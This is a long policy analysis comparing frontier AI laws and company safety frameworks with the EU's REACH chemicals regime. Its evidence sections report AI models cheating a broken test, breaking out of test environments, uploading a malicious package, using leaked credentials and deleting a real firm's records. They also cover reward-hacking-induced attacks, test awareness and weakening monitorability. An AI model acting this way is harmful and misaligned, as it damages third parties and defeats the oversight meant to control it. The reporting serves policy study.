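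California came close to enacting a stronger duty. Clymer and colleagues note that a 2024 bill asked developers for a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities. The governor vetoed an amended version, known as SB 1047. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) links the veto to concerns about fragmented regulation and the need for federal coordination. Safety cases remained mainly in company policies.

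### Conditional commitments

The AI idea closest to a hazard trigger came from a company, Anthropic, which published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It had developed the policy with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), METR published a more general version later that month. Holden Karnofsky then described their common structure as "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. He argued that people who disagreed about how soon catastrophic risks might arrive could still agree on what to do if those risks arrived, and that voluntary promises could serve as prototypes for law.

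The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer adding stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring if tests find that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or similar weapons. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says such thresholds define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. A model may proceed if it is below the threshold or has adequate safeguards.

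This is how REACH treats SVHCs, except that the developer chooses the criteria and decides, in place of a public authority, whether its model meets them. Missing evidence therefore benefits the developer, since a capability that its tests fail to detect triggers nothing.

Within weeks, *Taking control* (2023) criticised the policies for allowing dangerous development to continue until the risks have already materialised. That is too strong, since a developer can set its thresholds well short of actual harm, but the objection to letting development continue by default is fair. The paper proposed instead to prohibit development above a compute threshold unless the developer gave affirmative evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety* (2024) developed this idea with principles from nuclear safety and other fields, and proposed that regulators set the acceptable levels of risk. *Intolerable Risk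 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also supported the approach, but no government had made it a general rule for frontier models by 2026.

*Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. If nobody can meet the burden of persuasion, a rule that imposes it in effect bans everything above the threshold. Some supporters would welcome a ban, but that is a different policy from granting permission based on evidence. REACH separates the two by using its restriction process for total bans.

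Conditional commitments spread much further than licensing did. An updated version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards proved inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, whereas adding a substance to the Authorisation List binds every company in the EU.

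## AI duties in force and in draft, 2025 and 2026

A company's promise to pause binds only that company, so legislators have tried to write common duties into law. By December 2026 the EU and California had such laws in force, New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and members of Congress had put forward three proposals. The laws use training compute as their starting criterion, while duties that depend on what a model can do exist almost only in companies' own policies.

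### The EU's threshold and the power of recall

The EU's AI Act requires documentation from every provider of a general-purpose model, and much more from providers whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that its model will reach it. Providers plan their computing in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but must substantiate the argument.

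The Commission can also designate a smaller model, using criteria such as its abilities and its number of users. This resembles REACH's Candidate List.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show compliance, explains these duties in more detail. It sets the deadline for a first incident report at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

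A company that follows the Code normally sends the Commission a safety report by the time it releases the model and does not wait for a reply. In this respect the AI Act is looser than REACH registration, which at least includes a completeness check.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To take a model off the market, the Commission must make its case while the model is on sale, as the authorities must for a REACH restriction. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, a much shorter grace period than REACH gave to existing substances.

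### California and New York

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, after the veto of SB 1047, and New York's RAISE Act closely resembles it. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold, and reserve most duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
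|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
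| Can the authority stop a release? | Not in advance, but it can restrict or recall a model | No | No |

A developer that trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ calculations has the full set of duties to the Commission if it sells in the EU, but none to California. A developer that uses 2 × 10²⁶ calculations and earns $300 million a year must publish a basic report in California when it releases the model, and must report incidents. If it earned $600 million, it would also have to publish a safety framework and follow it.

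In the framework, a large developer explains how it decides whether a model can contribute to a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. The developer chooses the thresholds, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own rules. The developer may change the framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. REACH's research exemption leaves the comparable stage for chemicals largely to the company.

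A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million in the EU, whereas a California penalty of $1 million would hardly affect it.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It finds that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Most stricter proposals failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York do not. Sponsors added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but later dropped it, and New York's legislators also dropped it from their bill. Illinois kept it in SB 315, approved in 2026. CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were modest ones that mirror what companies already do.

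The definition of an incident is also narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both state laws generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. A developer that loses control of a model may therefore have nothing to report if nobody gets hurt. The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If ten separate attacks with the same model each killed ten people, none would reach the threshold.

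According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in November 2026 California's leaders proposed to go further, with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories.

### Three proposals in Congress

The US has no federal law of this kind. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing before release, and five developers have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government also used export controls to block non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House formed a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*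 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the force ordered work on incident reporting at its first meeting. The force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The three proposals would write such powers into law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

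| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards |
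| Status | Bill, revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December |

FRONTIER is the closest to registration. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks after a much longer discussion draft, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record from a bill-tracking service, shows that version before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its duties rise with a developer's size, as set out in *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan:

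- A developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents.
- If it also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, it must publish a safety framework, register and undergo a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue, with at least $10 billion in AI spending, it must also hire a licensed verifier, which continually assesses whether its safeguards are adequate.

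A developer's revenue and spending include those of its affiliated companies, so it cannot split itself up to stay in a lower tier. REACH, by contrast, counts each company's tonnage separately.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to the benefit test for REACH authorisation, but the result differs in cases of doubt. A developer that fails the Act's test does not automatically lose the right to release. The verifier must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce only if it finds an *imminent* catastrophic risk, and must do so within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must justify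 the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

The authority bears the burden of persuasion, but it can stop the model before meeting that burden. REACH's Article 129 works similarly, letting a country act at once if it can soon defend its measure. For a technology that changes within months, this is a more useful template than the ordinary restriction procedure. But the July text would also have barred other federal bodies from restricting a model on those grounds, and states from adding new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports. Trahan's November revision made the federal rules a minimum and added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill.

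The MONITOR Act comes closest to authorisation. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would, in effect, formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Their description suggests that testing under that approach, though still voluntary on paper, already works somewhat like licensing.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". No rule in REACH limits how fast a company may develop new chemicals. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs called the Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and promised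 civil penalties.

Hashim and colleagues favour strong regulation and rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but they point out that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Until the rest of the law applied, evaluators would have no standards to test against, and the government would be relying on emergency orders, the one power that requires it to spot a danger by itself.

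### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published a plan for a federal law on 2 June 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) identifies the central provision as a compulsory test by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead without the result if CAISI missed a deadline.

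The test would therefore constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to finish it. Delays at the agency would help the developer, as they help companies under REACH and did under the FDA's early 60-day limit. Even without a veto, the test could be useful, since officials would learn what a model can do before its release. It would do more if bad results made a developer easier to sue. The blueprint includes liability for severe harm, but Khan notes that this provision is only a single principle with no workable standard.

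Khan also objects that "severe risk" is undefined, although several duties depend on it, and that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The blueprint would also override state laws. If Congress overrode them first, the state duties would disappear years before the federal ones could work. She adds that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than creating a private auditing industry.

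Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. But in October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are under existing law. Legislators would be unwise to rely on either company's first proposal to predict what it will accept later.

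### Company frameworks as hazard triggers

The if-then commitments in companies' own frameworks are the only widely used rules triggered directly by a dangerous ability, and they have worked at least in part. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter security and misuse filters to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI did the same that July for an agent built into ChatGPT, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice make such weapons. Both companies added safeguards because they were uncertain, the reverse of what happens when a REACH dossier has a gap.

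These safeguards let the companies keep selling, but the promise to stop was much harder to keep, as Anthropic's reversal in February 2026 showed. Its revised policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in 2025, to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. California's law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic changed its policy. The law allows a developer to rewrite its framework as long as the developer explains why.

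Companies did stop some work later in the year, though no law required it. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its November paper *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It has also adopted safety cases, but its own staff decide whether to accept them.

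On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as one would expect when other companies continue.

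The pauses show that developers will accept some disadvantage without a legal order, but none of them resulted from a published threshold that outsiders could have checked in advance. The September pause came after a breach, and Anthropic delayed on its own judgement, so the next developer in the same position could reasonably do nothing.

### Why compute is a weakening stand-in for capability

A compute threshold spares most firms, because only a few can afford the largest training runs, but better training methods steadily weaken its link to capability. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, published in 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If C₀ is the compute a certain performance needs today, then after t months it needs

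C(t) = C₀ · 2^(−t/8)

At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ calculations to train, the American threshold, could be matched with 10²⁵, the EU threshold, after about 27 months. The plausible range is one and a half to four years. The estimate uses data up to 2023, so the rate may since have changed, but any steady improvement will eventually bring dangerous models below a fixed threshold.

Developers can also stay below the EU training threshold in other ways. They can give a small model some of a stronger one's ability with less computation by training it on the stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Newer models also do more of their calculations when answering questions, and training thresholds don't include these. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that rivalled leading American models on many tests,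 took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than a third of the EU figure.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly address this by counting later training as well as the original run. But the July text of the U.S. House bill only lets the regulator raise the thresholds, not lower them, after a review at least every two years. Raising them exempts companies whose large models have become ordinary, but still leaves out smaller models that become dangerous. If efficiency keeps improving, the regulator would need the power to lower them too.

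The tiers based on spending are more reliable, because a developer that becomes more efficient usually spends the savings on further development. They would still miss a small firm that distils someone else's model. The EU can designate such a model, but only if officials find out about it. REACH's authorities had the same difficulty with low-tonnage chemicals, for which they had the least data.

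### AI duties beside the steps of REACH

The AI Act's outright bans on some uses, including social scoring, resemble entries in REACH's restriction list. For general-purpose models, the closest parallels to REACH are as follows.

| AI regime in December 2026 | Nearest REACH step | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification and documents, in force | Registration | No completeness check before release |
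| EU designation of smaller models, in force | Candidate List | Designation brings duties to test and reduce risk |
| EU document requests and tests, in force | Compliance check and substance evaluation | Officials can test the model themselves |
| EU restriction or recall, in force | Restriction | Aimed at one model at a time |
| California's SB 53, in force | Registration | The company writes its own framework |
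| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration | The same, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | Registration, with emergency restrictions | Outside verifiers do the checking |
| MONITOR Act, bill | Authorisation | Covers advanced models generally, not only listed hazards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Authorisation and restriction | Could also limit the pace of development |
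| OpenAI's blueprint, company proposal | Compliance check | Lapses at a deadline |
| Company frameworks, voluntary | Candidate List and the duty to control risk | The company judges its own model |
| Nothing in force | Authorisation, with the burden of persuasion on the applicant | Only the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals come close |
| Nothing in force | A minimum share of dossiers that officials must check | The EU has the power to check but no quota |
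| Nothing in force | Restriction of a whole group, as proposed for PFAS | No law bans a class of models for a shared ability |

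## What counted as evidence of AI hazard by late 2026

AI laws mostly rely on counts of calculations rather than tests for dangerous abilities, partly because nobody has agreed which test results would show whether a system is hazardous. A legal duty triggered by hazard works only if companies, officials and courts accept some way of establishing the hazard. Chemicals law has developed one over decades.

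### How chemicals law establishes a hazard

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines for running each standard test. For the 90-day rat study that REACH requires from 100 tonnes, a laboratory must use at least three dose levels and an untreated group, with at least ten males and ten females in each, for a total of at least 80 rats. Under a 1981 agreement, OECD members accept each other's results if the laboratory followed the guideline and the rules of good laboratory practice.

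Good laboratory practice rules cover how a laboratory plans a study, records the data and keeps them for inspection. Governments adopted them after American investigators found in the 1970s that a large contract laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had falsified studies. REACH requires new toxicity tests to follow them.

Companies classify the hazards of their own substances, but for serious hazards such as cancer, a national authority can propose a harmonised classification. ECHA's risk committee has 18 months to give an opinion, and the Commission can then make the classification binding on every seller in the EU. A carcinogen usually qualifies as a substance of very high concern (SVHC) on the evidence of this classification.

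A rat study does not tell anyone what dose is safe for people, so ECHA's guidance supplies default assumptions. Suppose rats show no harm at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day over 90 days. The assessor divides by 4 because small animals process chemicals faster, by 2.5 for other differences between species, by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and by 2 because people may be exposed for much longer than 90 days:

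100 / (4 × 2.5 × 10 × 2) = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day

For workers, who are on average healthier than the general public, the factor is 5 instead of 10, which doubles the result. An assessor with better data can replace a default, but nobody has to argue over the numbers each time.

Chemicals law has agreed test methods, so officials can act on a result without first defending the test, but the results may still be inaccurate. Stoykova reports that six of the most common OECD animal tests have given different results when repeated, and that animal tests became the standard without the validation that regulators now demand of alternatives. She adds that policy influences how agencies extrapolate from animals to people, so they can reach different conclusions. Agreement can also take a long time. REACH named hormone disruptors as a concern in 2006, but the EU created hazard classes for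 them only in 2023.

AI has very little of this:

| What a hazard finding needs | Chemicals | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard test | OECD guidelines | Each developer chooses its own |
| Trustworthy testing | Good laboratory practice, with inspections | No common rules |
| An official finding | Harmonised classification | Companies apply their own thresholds |
| A step from the test to real life | Default factors | No agreed method |

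*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review requested by the state's governor, called AI evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc". *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, September 2026) still called for better ways to measure safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements.

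### Capability tests

The usual way to test for a dangerous ability is to give a model tasks that require it. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 questions about what to do when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. Virologists with internet access got about 22% right on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model got about 44%. Bommasani and colleagues note that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts.

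The test shows that a model can give better written advice than most specialists, but not that a novice with that advice could grow a virus, which also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. To find out, researchers would have to give some novices the model and others only a search engine, then compare how they did in a laboratory. Bommasani and colleagues think policymakers should focus on the extra risk that AI creates, but they found no common standard for measuring it.

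Companies also interpret their results differently. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks, set below the point where a model would cut the cost of a major attack by a factor of ten. These statements are about different abilities at different levels, so a regulator could not use them to rank the models.

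Governments run tests too. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology, chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards among the subjects. AISI does not sell models, so it has less reason than a developer to prefer a reassuring result.

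A high score on a capability test is good evidence that a model has the ability, if the model did not cheat or see the answers in training. A low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, since better prompts or tools might bring it out. In one AISI cyber test that a setup error had made impossible to complete, the model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into AISI's test systems. AISI treats the amount of cheating it detects as a lower bound on how much occurs.

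AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Chemical tests don't have this problem, because a chemical has the same effect on a rat whether or not anyone is measuring it. Overseers also monitor AI models in use, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

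### Incidents in real systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI models attacked real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases involving its Claude models. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case in a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

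In all four cases, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error in a contractor's test environment had left the connection open. The cases involved four models and seven runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it recognised the system was real.

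In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record, after editing the evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to misaligned behaviour. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

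These incidents prove that AI agents can cause this kind of harm outside the laboratory, which a test can only suggest. They also show the limits of testing, because Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. But incidents come too late to prevent the first harm, and the public usually depends on the company to find and report them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic has since given the testing organisation METR wide access for an independent investigation.

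It is also hard to calculate a rate from incidents. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million records, of which an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of the recorded runs gave the model no opportunity to attack anything real. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs that had an open connection and a task the model could not finish honestly, which was surely far smaller.

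Testing for a hazard can itself cause harm. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the actions as sustained and directed against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most testing by October.

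California took OpenAI to court in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including a July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). The number is an allegation, and it presumably rests on a wider definition of an incident than state AI laws use.

### Behaviour in constructed settings

Researchers can also put a model in a simulated situation and record what it does. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

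This method lets researchers change one thing at a time, as toxicologists do with doses. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its production models on it, none of which attacked. It also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to be more willing to exploit flaws in its tasks, which is called reward hacking. That version attacked in 38% of runs (uncertainty range about 26% to 52%). This is good evidence that flawed training can cause such attacks, which is very hard to learn from an incident.

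The width of that margin suggests about 50 runs. A model that attacks 6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of showing no attacks in 50 runs. So if the other models also had about 50 runs each, a result of zero rules out only attack rates above roughly 6%, and only in that one scenario.

The harder problem is applying the result to the real world. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how worrying the 30% is. Toxicologists divide doses from rat studies by agreed factors to set limits for people, but there is no agreed way to convert a 30% rate in simulation into a rate in real use. The real rate could be higher or lower, because a model might behave worse when it treats nothing as real, or better when it detects a test.

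### Expert forecasts

Forecasts can cover harms that have never happened. In a Forecasting Research Institute study published in July 2025, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

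On those figures, this ability would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000). Of the four kinds of evidence, only this one gives a regulator a number to weigh against the cost of safeguards.

But the 1.5% estimate is only a summary of opinions. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030, and o3 had already reached it by the time the study came out. Their mistake shows that they were out of touch with the technology they were judging, though not whether 1.5% is too high or too low. Such epidemics are also too rare for anyone to check the estimate against experience. Experts disagree widely as well. Bommasani and colleagues found that some thought the most severe AI risks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months.

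### Acting early or waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which models improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

The dilemma is less severe if governments can get evidence sooner. Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules for this, under which developers would publish information about their training data, safety practices and tests. The law would protect whistleblowers, and outside researchers who test models in good faith. A reporting system would collect reports of harms that occur after release, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which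 AI researchers agree, also asks governments to set up reporting by frontier developers as a source of evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should use the AI industry's expertise and verify its claims independently. They cite two historical examples. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which limited consumers' choices and led to expensive lawsuits, and energy companies had internal documents on climate risk that outsiders needed to check. They do not accuse AI companies of the same conduct.

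The report also argues that governments need not wait for observed harm, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. The comparison is somewhat weak because physicists have a theory that predicts what a bomb will do, whereas no theory predicts how a new AI model will behave. The argument is stronger when it rests on simulations and past cases, which the report also counts as evidence.

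REACH registration is a rule of this kind, and little evidence accumulated under American chemicals law before 2016, which lacked one. A reporting duty also imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small. But it does not oblige anyone to act on the reports, and a government can put off a decision indefinitely by continuing to ask for more data.

### Who sets the default assumptions

More data will not settle every dispute, because interpreting data requires assumptions. The AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen makes this argument in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, using the history of American environmental health law. In the 1970s, federal agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they extrapolated differently from high doses in animals to low doses in people.

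Estimates of harm can depend heavily on the method of extrapolating from high doses to low ones. In a made-up example, a chemical gives 10% of animals cancer at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and 50 million people take in 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day. If risk falls in proportion to dose, each person's risk is 10% × 0.01/100, or 1 in 100,000, and the chemical causes 500 cancers. If doses below 1 milligram per kilogram a day are harmless, it causes none. The animal study cannot show which assumption is right, because detecting so small an effect would take an enormous number of animals.

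A 1983 report for the US government, known as the Red Book, was meant to restore trust in these estimates. It separated risk assessment, which covers how large a harm is and how sure anyone can be, from risk management, which covers what to do about it. It also recommended that agencies state their assumptions openly. The separation is hard to maintain. Bogen writes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its long-standing assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and to adopt fixed limits within 18 months. Bogen points out that the order cited no supporting evidence and was meant to expand nuclear power.

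She sees the same danger in AI, where it is often unclear how much a developer's choice of test affected its finding that a model was fit for release. In one example from Anthropic's assessment, how alarming an attack looked depended on what the monitor could read. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI attack when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

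The other example dates from before the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with extra exercises in respecting limits and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. It had in effect treated a small, uncertain difference in safety as no difference. If it had treated the difference as real, the same test results would have favoured the other version.

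Bogen's sentence is slightly too strong, because evidence can overturn a default, as it did when Anthropic's later experiments contradicted its first explanation of the incidents. But this happened after the harm, and only because the company chose to keep investigating. REACH also assigns assessment and decisions to separate public bodies, whereas a frontier developer usually handles both itself.

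Bogen does not expect better measurement to end such disputes. She cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who warned that increasingly precise calculation could become a permanent reason to delay action on obvious harms. She also thinks the uncertainties about frontier models distract from simpler systems, such as biased hiring tools, whose effects people can already measure.

She admits that the comparison has limits. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation does not change, but developers keep releasing new models, and a small modification can change how safe a model is. A safety finding may therefore be out of date after the model's next update, whereas a cancer classification can stand for decades. Restricting generative models also raises questions of free expression that do not arise for industrial chemicals, because the models produce text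 and images.

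## What the REACH record suggests for an AI regime

A company can put a chemical on the EU market three weeks after filing a dossier, but the authorities take years to act on what they learn about it. *The Need for Speed* (Santos, Buonsante et al., 2022) traced 1,109 chemicals through the EU's procedures since 2007. The median time was six months for a Candidate List listing, five years and seven months for a restriction, and nine years and three months for an authorisation decision. The paper's publisher, the European Environmental Bureau, campaigns for faster bans, but the dates come from public files. The true medians are probably longer, because the paper treats undecided cases as if the Commission had ruled on 1 March 2022.

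Some of the causes are peculiar to chemicals. Others would slow down any law that ties duties to evidence.

### Checks and the power to revoke

REACH required companies to file data, but much of the data was poor because companies could sell their chemicals whether or not it was sound. The German reviews found that at least a quarter to a third of the items in the higher tonnage bands fell short. According to Santos and colleagues, companies never updated 64% of registrations between 2008 and 2017.

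ECHA could do little about companies that ignored a final evaluation decision, because the law does not let it revoke their registrations. It explained this in a paper for national authorities, which Chemycal's trade notice *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions* summarises. More checking has nevertheless helped. EU Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports*, a page on an EU website for industry, lists better dossiers among the improvements in ECHA's 2026 review, though many substances still await full evaluation.

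The lesson applies to AI with little change, because an AI developer also knows more about its product than officials do and also gains from a file that looks complete. An AI law therefore needs to require a minimum amount of checking and include a penalty that affects sales.

The chemical industry has accepted the idea of revocation, although companies could object that it is too blunt, since it would take away a product that customers rely on because of a fault in the paperwork. In *Stepping up enforcement of REACH* (2021), the industry association Cefic supported letting ECHA revoke registrations, provided there were clear conditions and a sound legal process. It reasoned that this would put EU and non-EU firms on an equal footing. Santos and colleagues suggested giving ECHA six months to draft a decision and the company three years to comply before it loses the registration. Three years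 is too long for AI, but the same sequence could run in weeks.

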